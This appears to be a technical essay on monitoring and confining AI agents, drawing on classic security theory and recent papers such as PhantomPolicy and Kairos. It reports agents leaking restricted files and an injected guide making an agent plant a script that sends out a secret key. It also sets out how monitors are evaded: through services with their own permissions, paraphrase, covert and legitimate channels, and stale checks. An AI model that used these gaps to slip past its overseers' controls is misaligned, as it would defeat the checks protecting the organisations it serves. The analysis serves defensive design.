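The database cases are examples of a wider problem, because agents often work through services that have their own permissions, such as a database server, a calendar or a program that fetches files. The agent sends a permitted request, and the service then does something the agent could not have done directly. A monitor that follows the agent and the programs it starts will not cover the service, which was already running under someone else's control.

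The office assistant might add an outside guest to a meeting and paste part of a confidential report into the description. The calendar server would then email that text to the guest in the invitation. The rule about outside email would not apply, because the assistant itself sent no email, and a network check on the assistant's machine would show only a connection to the company's own calendar.

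*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face partly to incomplete mediation, but says the incident does not prove that containment is impossible.

The owners of a shared service can close such a gap by making the service check the requesting agent's permissions as well as its own. In the calendar example, the server would have to apply the office's rule on outside recipients before sending the invitation. The service then becomes part of the trusted computing base, so it must withstand attack and be simple enough to analyse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that this is hard for a large service with many purposes.

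### One open path

*CONTINUITY*, the framework for combining security controls, tests what happens when a single path goes unchecked. In its design, each component that handles an action signs a record of what it changed, and a final check immediately before the effect requires a permit for that exact action. The experiment leaves the signatures, records and permits working but adds one route that performs the action directly. The harmful effect then happens at once. The experiment is a control to confirm that the protection depends on the permit check being unavoidable.

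The experiment was part of a larger set of tests, for which the developers defined 32 kinds of fault and tested each in four settings: email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents. They ran 20 attacks on each of the 128 combinations. The complete system allowed no harmful effect in any of the 2,560 attacks, and it finished all 700 harmless tasks. When the developers switched off complete mediation and left the other protections on, faults in 24 of the 128 combinations succeeded. Presumably these were the six kinds of fault that only the final check can catch, in each of the four settings.

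The tests also included a system that checked actions at a gateway and trusted every component after it. It kept the faults contained in only 4 of the 128 combinations, mostly because later components could change an approved action. Adding a permit check at the end, without a verified link between the two checks, raised that number to 44.

The founders of a security company built both the system and its tests. The attacks were synthetic, and no language model took part, because every attack began with an action the attacker had already chosen. The zero result therefore shows that the code worked as designed on faults the designers had thought of. The control experiment is more informative, because its result doesn't depend on how many faults they thought of.

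Finding every path is difficult because the same effect can have many causes. *CONTINUITY* notes that email, a web request, a browser, a shell command and a remote agent can all disclose the same data. It advises reviewers to start from the effect and look for everything that could cause it, instead of going through the list of registered tools. Reviewing the office assistant's tools would cover email and folder sharing, but reviewers who asked how a report could leave the company would also have to consider scripts and calendar invitations.

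Son's own system shows how such a count can go wrong. Its gateway runs inside the kernel of Anima OS, an operating system that Son wrote for agents. In the first version of the paper, Son claimed that the gateway checked all 123 paths from agents to the system. Son later rebuilt the test and withdrew the claim. The revised paper lists 59 paths, six of which reach protected resources without a check. Son now claims complete mediation only for agents inside the system's sandbox, and the six open paths are calls available to programs outside it. The new count still comes from the system's sole author and covers only the paths that Son listed.

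### The monitor as a target

Even if every action reaches the monitor, the monitor may give the wrong answer because someone has altered it or because it has a bug.

For an agent that edits files, protecting the monitor includes protecting its settings. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session may be able to write to the locations where Claude Code loads its configuration. The session could then leave behind permission rules or commands that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which encloses the whole agent program, blocks the riskiest of these writes automatically and leaves administrators to block the rest. Zheng and colleagues let agents write rules for themselves, but the kernel accepts a new rule only if it leaves all the inherited ones intact. A compromised agent can therefore discard restrictions it wrote for itself but not those loaded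 before it started.

The check also has to be active before anything else runs. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that violated this requirement. In the most direct case, the program read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a command in those settings could run before the user answered. Anthropic fixed all three by postponing such steps until the user agrees.

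Bugs are most likely in new code. Anthropic reports that standard components, such as virtual machines and the operating system's own filters, held up in all its products, while the parts its engineers built around them had flaws. The standard components had already survived years of attack by people with ample resources.

Size matters for the same reason. The kernel that contains Son's gateway has about 194,000 lines of code, and a flaw anywhere in it could compromise the gateway. Anderson considered an operating system of similar length too large to analyse. ActPlane's enforcement engine has only about 1,800 lines, but it runs inside the Linux kernel, and its guarantee does not cover a compromise of that kernel. Zheng and colleagues also exclude the program that translates rules for the engine from the trusted computing base, arguing that a bug there weakens only the agent's own rules.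 This seems too generous, because the program also translates the rules the agent should not be able to weaken.

A formal proof can rule out some bugs in the part of the monitor that makes decisions. The best-known example is Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. Its developers modeled the decision engine in Lean and proved, among other things, that the model refuses any request that no rule permits and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it. The engine that applications run is a separate program written in Rust. The developers test it against the Lean model on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, which provides strong evidence that the two agree but not a proof.

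These results concern the decisions Cedar returns when an application queries it. If a developer logs Cedar's refusals but runs the tools anyway, the agent will have no protection even though every decision is correct.

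## Does the check see what the action will really do?

Even if the office has closed every gap around its monitor, so that no action takes effect without a decision, a confidential report can still leak through an internal mailing list. Suppose a contractor at another firm subscribes to the project team's list. When someone sends the report to the list, the event shows only the list's company address, so the monitor will allow it and the contractor will receive the report.

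Every event leaves out some details of the action, and its designer chooses which. In the web-testing contract of David and colleagues, a network request's parameters are its destination, port, protocol, method and size, but not the page requested or the request's contents. Requests for the client's user list and for its admin page are therefore recorded as events that differ only in size and time. These parameters are enough for a rule about destinations and methods, but a rule about particular pages would need a different event.

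### One effect, many descriptions

A file usually has more than one name. A program can refer to it by its full location, by its location relative to the current folder, or through a symbolic link, which is a small file that redirects to another one. A rule that protects the file under one name works only if the monitor recognises that all the other names refer to the same file.

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes this problem in Janus, a monitor that confined ordinary programs by checking their system calls. The usual remedy is canonicalisation, converting every description into one standard form before comparing it with the rules. Janus at first did the conversion itself and got it wrong, partly because the same name can lead to different files depending on which program uses it. The developers then had Janus call the operating system's own conversion routine on behalf of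 the monitored program. This gave the right answer and removed several hundred lines from the monitor's decision-making code.

The original mistake is an example of a more general one, in which the monitor and the program that carries out the action read the same text differently. An agent's tool calls often contain text that another program will interpret, such as a shell command, a web address or a database query. If the monitor reads a recipient field as one address and the mail server reads it as two, the monitor approves one recipient and the server sends the message to both. A safer design interprets the text once and passes the result, instead of the original text, to the program that carries out the action.

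The checker's records can also differ from the operating system's actual state. Janus kept its own record of which protocol each network connection used, and one kind of system call could leave that record out of date. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and several other people had reviewed it, but the mistake was found only during a rewrite several years later. Garfinkel advises querying the operating system directly instead of keeping a copy of its state.

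Developers can avoid much of this interpretation by giving the agent narrow tools with typed arguments. The office's email tool might accept only an entry in the company directory and a document number from the file store. Each recipient and document would then have a single form, with no text to misread. However, the assistant couldn't write to a new customer until someone had added them to the directory. Some tools can't be narrowed this way. A tool for running programs, for example, is useful because it accepts almost anything.

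Canonical forms also require a name to refer to something definite, as file names and network addresses do. The meaning of a message is not definite in this way. A confidential sales figure is still confidential after the agent rounds it, translates it or describes it in words, and no canonical form covers every such version.

### Between the check and the effect

A description can be correct when the monitor checks it and wrong by the time the action runs. Suppose the office's monitor now looks up the subscribers of every mailing list. It finds only employees on the project list and allows the email. Before the mail server sends the copies, someone adds the contractor to the list. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted saved results of earlier checks for the same reason, although here the result may be only milliseconds old.

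Janus was open to such gaps because one program made the decision and the operating system then carried out the call. In between, another program could change the memory that held the call's arguments, or change which file a name led to. Watson demonstrated such attacks on three systems that added checks to system calls in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007). The attacks could give a program permissions it shouldn't have had, or keep its actions out of the audit log. Researchers are still working on the pitfalls of adding such checks. In *Clair Obscur* (2025), Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues present a new system meant to solve them.

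The remedy is to make the check and the action atomic, which means that nothing relevant can change between them. Janus copied a call's arguments into memory that the monitored program couldn't alter, then checked the copy and executed the call with it. This took up about a quarter of the code in its kernel component. But copying a file's name doesn't stop anyone from changing which file the name leads to. Garfinkel considers three increasingly strict bans on symbolic links and finds that each can be bypassed, because other permitted operations could produce the same effect. A more promising approach was a proxy, a trusted process that opens files for the monitored program. It follows the name one step at a time and checks each step, so the file it checks is the file it opens.

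The office could do something similar by having the monitor replace the list's address with the individual addresses it had just checked. Anyone who subscribed after the check would then receive nothing. Sharing a folder with a group is harder, because anyone who joins the group later will also be able to open the folder, and a check at the time of sharing can't cover them. The owners would need another check whenever the group changes or somebody opens the folder.

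David and colleagues face the same difficulty with domain names, because a domain's owner can point it at a different machine at any time. Their design looks up the network addresses of authorised names in advance, keeps them for a stated interval, and requires a new lookup if the addresses change. A shorter interval leaves less time for the addresses to become outdated, but an address can still change between the check and the action.

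### Whose authority?

A monitor can have a complete and current description of an action without any information about who wanted it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, collected statistics about its own use, and the operators let it save them by giving it permission to write files in its home directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. The compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the records.

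Every access went through the check, which had an accurate description of the program, the operation and the file, but not of whose authority the compiler was using. The compiler had its own permission for the statistics and its user's permission for the debugging output, and it could not specify which one a request relied on. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

Extra checks inside the compiler would not have worked well. Banning the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

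Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

An AI agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The office assistant acts with its user's permissions while it reads text from strangers. If an incoming email persuades it to share a folder, the monitor receives the same event as it would if the user had asked. Capabilities help only in part, because the agent already holds the user's capabilities and the planted text influences which ones it uses. The owners can reduce the danger by giving the agent fewer capabilities. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking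 Problem*, propose capabilities that last for one task and specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose. They leave open how finely to divide such permissions. If the task is to share folders with outside auditors, the assistant needs the permission that an attacker would want it to misuse.

### Information outside the description

Even with perfect knowledge of each action and its authority, a monitor may overlook information that the action carries. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program on confidential data so that it can't transmit the data to anyone except its caller. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

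- **Storage channels:** the program writes something that another program can read, immediately or later.
- **Legitimate channels:** the program hides data in an output it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- **Covert channels:** the program uses something that nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on how busy the computer is.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also warned that a leak of confidential data will generally leave no sign. The data's owners therefore can't count on discovering afterwards which channel their monitor missed.

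Covert channels exist even in software without bugs. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Lecture slides from Purdue University quote Steven Lipner's 1975 conclusion that closing the covert channel seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty, while storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency.

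Lipner's optimism about legitimate channels is hard to share for agents that write ordinary prose. The assistant can put a confidential paragraph into a legitimate message, and a check on the recipient won't detect it. In an example from Tran and colleagues, medical details that are appropriate for a health application violate privacy when they reach a restaurant-booking service. Most attackers would also find this kind of channel far more convenient than one based on timing.

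### The observability boundary

David and colleagues express these limits in a general form. Their function obs returns the parts of an event that the monitor can use in a decision. Applied to a trace τ, it gives the sequence of those parts. Let B be the set of traces that the owners accept. B is observable if, for every pair of traces,

obs(τ₁) = obs(τ₂) ⇒ (τ₁ ∈ B ⇔ τ₂ ∈ B).

In words, two traces that give the monitor the same information are either both acceptable or both unacceptable.

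The theorem concerns a monitor that can only allow or refuse each event and that bases its decisions only on what obs returns. Such a monitor enforces B if it is sound and transparent. It is sound if the trace of allowed events is always in B, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it allows every event whenever the whole proposed trace is in B. By the theorem, such a monitor can enforce B if and only if B is observable and every violation shows up within a finite number of events.

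As stated, the theorem proves very little, because it assumes both directions of its own conclusion. Anyone who applies it to a particular monitor has to establish them separately, which is why the paper calls it a schema. The part about observability, however, follows from the definitions in a few steps:

1. Suppose a monitor enforces B, and take two traces with the same observations, the first of which is in B.
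2. By transparency, the monitor allows every event in the first trace.
3. Its decisions depend only on the observations, which are the same, so it also allows every event in the second trace.
4. By soundness, whatever it allows is in B, so the second trace is in B too.

A monitor can therefore enforce a constraint only if the constraint never allows one trace and forbids another with identical observations. The intended constraint in the mailing list example fails this condition. On Monday every subscriber is an employee, and on Tuesday one is an outsider. The assistant sends the same report to the same address on both days, and the monitor's rules don't use the date, so it must give the same answer both times. If it allows the emails, it misses a violation on Tuesday, and if it refuses them, it blocks acceptable work on Monday. Deciding at random would not help, because the monitor would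 have the same chance of allowing either email.

Message content is also outside the boundary, because the contract's events have no field for it. The paper puts malicious intent outside it too, because a helpful agent and a hostile one can produce identical traces.

The owners of the office can resolve the dilemma by giving up transparency and refusing all confidential email to lists, which stops this leak but also blocks some legitimate work. Alternatively, they can add the missing fact, the list's current subscribers, to the event.

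### When the missing fact is in another system

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tests what happens when an action depends on such facts. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a set-up guide and a file called Team Reference Sheet, and the agent shares all three. The third file is a headcount plan that the human resources department had put there temporarily and that only its staff and managers may read. There is no attacker, the user is allowed to share files, and nothing the agent can read mentions the restriction.

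Their benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 120 cases set in a fictional company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. In 60 cases, carrying out the request breaks company policy. The other 60 have a similar structure, but the request is acceptable. The violations fall into eight categories, including messaging people who no longer work with the company and deleting email relevant to an ongoing legal dispute. Names are deliberately ambiguous. For example, three contacts are called John Chen: a lawyer the company no longer uses, an outside lawyer it does use, and an employee.

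Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted every case, and human reviewers read all 600 traces. The reviewers changed 32 of the labels implied by the case design, because agents sometimes avoided an expected violation or committed an unexpected one. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases and in 2 to 8 of the 60 cases meant to be safe. Overall, 304 traces contained a violation.

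These rates are weak evidence of how often agents break company policy in practice. Wu and Gong chose cases that depend on hidden facts, and their prompt told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which they acknowledge probably raised the numbers. When they added the company's general rules to the prompt, but not the facts needed to apply them, violations in the risky cases fell from 286 of 300 to 122. The effect varied widely by model, with one still violating the policy in 51 of its 60 risky cases and another in 15.

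### A monitor with the facts

Wu and Gong then compared two checks on the completed traces. One was a simple content filter that searched for things like sums of money and the word "salary". They meant it as a reference point and don't claim it matches commercial products. The other was Sentinel, a monitor with access to the facts the agents lacked.

Sentinel keeps a graph of the company's people, documents, projects and groups, with details such as who may read each document. When an agent proposes an action, Sentinel works out how the action would change the graph. Sharing a file, for instance, adds a link that represents data flowing from the file to the recipient. Sentinel makes the change in a temporary copy and tests the result against seven rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user for clarification. For the onboarding folder, the new link would connect an engineer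 to a document restricted to human resources and managers, so Sentinel blocks the request.

| | Violations blocked (of 304) | Violations missed | Acceptable traces blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 122 | 182 | 5 |
| Sentinel | 267 | 37 | 5 |

Sentinel was right on 93.0% of the traces, compared with 68.8% for the filter. Both blocked five acceptable traces, so the difference comes almost entirely from the violations they caught. This is good evidence that the missing facts were the main obstacle in these cases, but weaker evidence about real companies, because the same team wrote the cases, the graph and the rules.

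Wu and Gong also state a theorem under which Sentinel has no false negatives and no false positives if two conditions hold. The graph must contain every fact needed to detect the violations, and the rules must correctly express the whole policy, including its edge cases. The benchmark met the first condition by design, so the 37 misses came from the second. In the terms used for the office, Sentinel's seven rules are the written policy and the reviewers' labels stand in for the intended constraint. The theorem assumes that the two agree, but they disagreed in the 37 traces Sentinel missed.

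Of the 37 misses, 24 were in the risky cases. In ten of these, Sentinel asked for clarification, which the researchers counted as a miss because Sentinel hadn't stopped the action by itself. A user who knew the policy might have stopped it, but many of the cases depend on the user not knowing it. The other 13 misses were in cases designed to be safe, where an agent did something harmful that the rules didn't anticipate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed the most violations in the safe cases, eight, and accounted for 16 of the 37 misses overall.

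Some of Sentinel's limits are the losses described above. When a user types confidential information into the conversation, Sentinel has no file to trace, so it searches outgoing email for the exact dollar amounts and percentages found in confidential documents. A paraphrase would get past this search. Sentinel also checks only the agent's tool calls, not its replies. The company's records didn't change during the test, so the test couldn't reveal a gap between check and use.

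In a further experiment, Wu and Gong removed people and documents from the graph at random. When 90% remained, Sentinel caught an average of 87% of violations, and when half remained, it caught 52%. Removing just one outside contact who appeared in many cases lowered the detection rate by 23 percentage points. With the full graph, Sentinel caught 100% of violations in this experiment but 88% in the human review, so this experiment's scoring was more lenient.

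Wu and Gong conclude that the main constraint on such a monitor is the completeness of its facts, and that better rules can't compensate for missing ones. The second claim is right, as the observability boundary suggests. The first goes too far, because all 37 misses occurred with every fact available.

Richer information also brings back the problem Garfinkel had with Janus. He advises basing decisions on as little state as possible, since every copied fact can become outdated. Sentinel needs a lot of state, and Wu and Gong suggest assembling it by synchronising data from staff directories, document systems and calendars. Each of those sources becomes part of the trusted computing base, because an error in any of them can make a correct rule produce a wrong decision. If the graph is a day old, it doesn't include a contractor who joined the mailing list this morning. The office could avoid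 the stale copy by getting the subscriber list from the mail server at the moment of sending, but the list of addresses wouldn't show whether an employee on it automatically forwards mail to a personal account.

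## Which constraints can a check on actions enforce at all?

Even if the office's monitor receives every action in time, along with every fact about it that the rules need, it can't enforce a rule such as "answer every customer's email eventually". However long a customer has waited, the assistant might still reply, so the monitor can never establish a violation. It also has no action to block, because the assistant's fault would be a failure to act.

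Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which constraints a monitor can enforce. It represents each run of a program as a trace, which may be infinite because some programs, such as mail servers, have no planned end. A policy is a test on the set of all traces that a system can produce. Many policies are properties, which means that each trace can be judged on its own and the system passes if every trace passes. For example, "Never email a confidential report to an outsider" is a property.

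### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish two basic kinds of property:

- **Safety:** nothing bad ever happens. Every violation shows within a finite number of events, and nothing that follows can undo it.
- **Liveness:** something good eventually happens. However a trace begins, some continuation of it satisfies the property.

The rule about confidential reports is a safety property, because no later action can undo the disclosure of a report. The rule about answering customers is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property combines a safety part with a liveness part, as in "answer every customer, and never with confidential data".

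In symbols, let σ be a trace and σ[..i] its first i events. A property G is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ G ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i] followed by τ is outside G, for every continuation τ.

The sequence σ[..i] is a bad prefix. In the office example, a bad prefix is any sequence of events that ends with a confidential report going to an outsider.

Schneider considered monitors that follow a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to violate the policy. They can enforce only safety properties, for these reasons:

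1. The monitor observes only the trace that is actually happening. It can't compare this trace with others the program might have produced, so the policy has to judge each trace on its own.
2. The monitor has no information about the future. If the events so far would be unacceptable as a complete run, it has to step in, because the program might end there. It therefore also rules out every continuation, including any that would have put things right.
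3. The monitor can reject a trace only after a finite number of events.

Every forbidden trace therefore begins with a finite sequence of actions that the monitor rejects and that no later actions can make acceptable. Constraints with this feature are called safety properties.

A monitor for an AI agent usually refuses one action and lets the agent carry on, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the program. He found that letting the monitor choose between stopping the program and notifying it of the violation would not allow it to enforce any more policies.

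David and colleagues leave liveness out of their theorem. Their web-testing contract can prevent the agent from sending its report anywhere except the operator's dashboard, but it can't make the agent send one. An agent that does nothing satisfies the contract. An attack can also succeed without any forbidden action, for example if a planted instruction leads the office assistant to ignore a customer's complaint.

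### Safety properties that a monitor can't enforce

The owners could require a reply within 24 hours. This is a safety property, because a missed deadline occurs at a definite moment and can't be undone. But the monitor can't enforce it. Schneider explains that a monitor must be able to prevent the next event, and here that event is the passing of time, which the monitor can't stop. A limit on the assistant's own steps would work, since the monitor can refuse the hundredth action after an unanswered email. The assistant would then stay within the rule, but the customer might still get no reply.

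*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) identifies another obstacle. In its example, adapted here to agents, only one agent may use an account at a time. When an agent announces that it has finished, the account passes to another agent, and the first may not use it again. A violation shows in a finite trace as an announcement followed by a use. By then, however, the second agent may already have the account, and in the example nobody can revoke either agent's access. To prevent the overlap, the monitor would have to determine at the announcement whether the first agent will ever use the account again. The paper concludes that Schneider's conditions give only an upper limit on what monitors can enforce. A monitor also needs a way to intervene before the harm is done.

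### A security automaton

Schneider introduced security automata, which specify safety properties that a monitor can enforce and also serve as designs for the monitor. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of transitions, which determine the next state from the current state and the event. If the current state has no transition for an event, the monitor blocks that event. Schneider's first example prohibits sending any message after reading a file. In the office, the corresponding rule would be "no outside email after reading a confidential file", which needs two states.

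| Current state | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unexposed (the starting state) | Read a confidential file | Allow, and change to Exposed |
| Unexposed | Anything else | Allow, and stay Unexposed |
| Exposed | Email an outside address | No transition, so refuse |
| Exposed | Anything else | Allow, and stay Exposed |

Suppose the assistant attempts five actions in one morning, and the owners' intended constraint is still that confidential documents must not reach outsiders.

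| Action | State before | Decision | Judged by the intended constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Email a press release to a journalist | Unexposed | Allow | True negative |
| 2. Read the confidential sales report | Unexposed | Allow | True negative |
| 3. Email a summary of the report to a colleague | Exposed | Allow | True negative |
| 4. Email the opening hours to a customer | Exposed | Refuse | False positive |
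| 5. Share the report's folder with an outsider by link | Exposed | Allow | False negative (a miss) |

The automaton doesn't block the folder because email is the only event it forbids. Schneider warned that his automaton captures the informal rule only if its "send" event covers every way of sending a message, including ways hidden deep inside the system. The same applies to reading. If a search tool returns a paragraph of the report, or a user pastes one into the conversation, the assistant has the information but the state stays Unexposed. The state also has to last as long as the information does. If the assistant saves notes on the report and its next session starts in the Unexposed state, it can read the notes and email their contents to anyone.

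The refused email about opening hours has nothing to do with the report. The automaton records only that the assistant has read a confidential file, and it has no transition back to Unexposed, so reading one such file blocks all outside email for the rest of the session. The owners could make the rule depend on the sources of an email's content, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* does, but the monitor would then have to track data as well as events.

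Security automata are easy to combine. The owners could add a second automaton that blocks sharing folders with outsiders after a confidential read, and run it beside the first. The monitor would enforce both rules by allowing an action only if both automata allowed it, but it would also refuse any action that either automaton refused needlessly.

### Holding an action back

Some constraints make an action acceptable only if another action follows it. Suppose the office requires an audit-log entry after every folder share. A trace that ends with a share violates the rule, but adding the entry repairs it, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions would have to refuse every share, because the assistant might stop before making the entry.

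Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that a monitor can enforce more constraints if it can also suppress an action and insert it later. They call such a monitor an edit automaton. In the office, it would hold back the share but tell the assistant that it had succeeded. Once the assistant made the log entry, the monitor would carry out both actions. If the entry never came, the outsider would never get the folder. Databases handle transactions similarly, so that a group of changes takes effect together or not at all.

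Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can be both sound and transparent for a class of properties called infinite renewal properties. For these properties, an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. The proof assumes that a program can decide whether any finite trace is acceptable, and that doing nothing is acceptable. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a session that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

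A monitor can enforce the audit-log rule if the assistant always logs one share before starting the next, because each entry makes the trace acceptable again. If the assistant instead always starts another share before logging the previous one, every share eventually gets its entry, but after the first share there is never a moment when all of them have one. A monitor waiting for such a moment would hold everything back forever.

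The owners could avoid this problem by requiring the log entry before the share. "No share without an earlier entry" is a safety property, and an ordinary monitor can enforce it. The log might then contain entries for shares that never happened, which most offices could probably tolerate.

Holding an action back also works only if the monitor can convincingly simulate the action. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and needs the reply. The monitor can't invent the reply, and if it sends the email to get one, it can't take the email back. Some other actions have a different effect if delayed, and some require secret keys that the monitor doesn't have.

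*Kairos* applies the idea to coding agents and sorts actions by whether it can hold them. It makes file changes in a copy that only the agent uses. It can hold a web request if the agent doesn't need the answer, but otherwise it has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. In the paper's example, a malicious guide leads an agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits code (saves a version of it). Such scripts are often legitimate, so the monitor holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits its code, the script tries to send a secret key off the machine. The written policy forbids this, so the monitor now has evidence to discard the script.

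In *Kairos*, the written policy settles most actions, and a language model or a person decides what happens to the actions it holds. *Kairos* guarantees that no action takes effect before it is released, but it does not guarantee that every release is right. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, *Kairos* reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%.

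### When one trace can't show the violation

The owners might want the stronger guarantee that confidential information does not influence anything outsiders receive. Suppose a confidential file records whether the company has agreed to be sold, and a customer asks for a meeting. Two possible assistants each read the file and then reply.

| | The file says "sale agreed" | The file says "no sale" |
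|---|---|---|
| Assistant A replies | "Friday works" | "Friday works" |
| Assistant B replies | "Friday works" | "Monday works" |

A customer who has worked out B's habits can learn about the sale from the day B proposes. But if the company has agreed to the sale, both assistants read the file and email "Friday works", so their traces are identical even though only B's reveals the sale. A monitor that inspects every word of the file and the email can't distinguish the two cases, because the difference depends on what the assistant would have written if the file had said something else.

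Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general theory of policies like this one, which judge a whole set of traces together. Their name for such a policy is a hyperproperty. One of their examples, observational determinism, requires a system to look deterministic to anyone without access to its secrets. In simplified form, if T is the set of all traces the system can produce, then for all t and t′ in T,

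public inputs of t = public inputs of t′ ⇒ public outputs of t = public outputs of t′.

Assistant B fails because its two traces have the same request from the customer but different replies. It takes both traces to show this.

A tester can sometimes obtain the second trace by running two copies of a system on different secrets and treating the pair as one larger system. A difference in public output is then an ordinary bad prefix of the combined run. This technique is called self-composition. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extends it to a larger class of hyperproperties for designs written in a formal specification language.

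If the owners tested their assistant with two versions of the file, matching replies would cover only those two versions. A language model may also word its answers differently from run to run even when the secret stays the same, and observational determinism would treat that as a violation. Clarkson and Schneider discuss definitions that allow random variation and require only that outsiders' observations be compatible with many possible secrets. No finite set of finite traces can show that a system violates these definitions, because further traces could always supply the missing possibilities.

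A monitor can even cause a leak by refusing actions, whereas extra refusals can't violate a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen at random. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A monitor works by removing traces, so it could remove all except those that output the secret bit, and the remaining system would reveal the secret. Similarly, if the office's monitor blocked replies only when the file said "sale agreed", a customer could learn about the sale by getting no reply.

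### A stricter rule in its place

A monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a safety property that is stricter than necessary. Schneider observed that monitors said to prevent information flow actually work this way. The office's two-state automaton does this if "outside email" covers everything outsiders can observe and "read" covers every way the assistant can obtain confidential information. Outsiders would then observe only what the assistant did before it had any confidential information, so that information could not have influenced what they observed.

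This is a conservative approximation, a rule that forbids everything the intended constraint forbids and also some acceptable things. It stops B from revealing the sale, but also stops A from sending its harmless reply. Because the two traces are identical, a monitor that must prevent every leak can't avoid this false positive.

The same approach can replace some liveness properties. A monitor cannot establish that an agent will eventually stop, but it can enforce a limit of 100 actions. An agent that needs 101 actions would then fail to finish its work.

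A stricter rule blocks fewer acceptable actions when it follows the intended constraint more closely. *Kairos* was also tested in a strict mode that refused every action its written policy couldn't approve. The agent completed 42.7% of the AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack, compared with 85.1% when *Kairos* could hold doubtful actions for a later decision. The share of successful attacks was about the same in both modes. A more precise policy would presumably have narrowed the gap in completed tasks, so the figures don't show how much strict rules reduce task completion in general.

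### Predicting a program and checking an event

If the owners replace monitoring with a checker that reads each of the assistant's scripts before it runs, the checker cannot always succeed, for the same reason that no procedure can vet every tool in advance. The general result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

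Some scripts are still easy to check despite the theorem, such as a ten-line script that only adds a column of numbers. But a checker that must handle every possible script will sometimes give a wrong answer or none at all. If it must always answer and never approve a dangerous script, it will reject some harmless ones, which is another conservative approximation.

Hamlen and colleagues compared this kind of examination, called static analysis, with monitoring and with program rewriting, which changes a program before it runs. For each method, the table gives one policy it can enforce exactly and one it can't.

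| Method | Can enforce | Can't enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The program stops within 100 steps | The program never writes to the part of the disk used for starting the computer |
| Monitoring | The program never writes to that part of the disk | The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist |
| Rewriting | The program behaves as if that file did not exist | The program stops for at least one possible input |

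A monitor can enforce the rule about the disk by intervening when the program is about to write there. This establishes only that the program hasn't broken the rule so far, not that it is harmless. Static analysis, when it works, has the practical advantage of finding the problem before the program has done anything that someone might need to undo.

Permissions raise a similar difficulty. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied systems whose permissions form a matrix like Anderson's, with commands that create users and files and pass permissions on. They asked whether any sequence of commands could add a given permission to a matrix entry that lacked it. They showed that no procedure can answer this for every such system, but they found one that works when each command makes only a single elementary change to the matrix.

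Neither result prevents a monitor from deciding about one concrete event, such as an email to a given address, if its rules always produce an answer. Datalog, the rule language in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, meets this condition because evaluating its rules on a finite set of facts always ends with a verdict. Rules in the paper can also call outside functions, and whoever adds one has to make sure that it finishes too.

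The limit applies again when the event is "run this program" and the rule concerns what the program will do. The monitor has only one event to judge, but the right decision depends on everything the program might do. The owners of the office could refuse all scripts, or accept only scripts in a language restricted enough that analysis always gives an answer. They could also let scripts start and check each file access and connection at the operating-system level, so that the monitor again judges one concrete event at a time.

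Permission to share works the same way. If the assistant asks to let a contractor pass on access to a folder, the monitor can check whether the rules allow this. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied a different question, whether an outsider could eventually get the folder as a result. The owners could forbid onward sharing altogether, or have the file store check each person who tries to open the folder.

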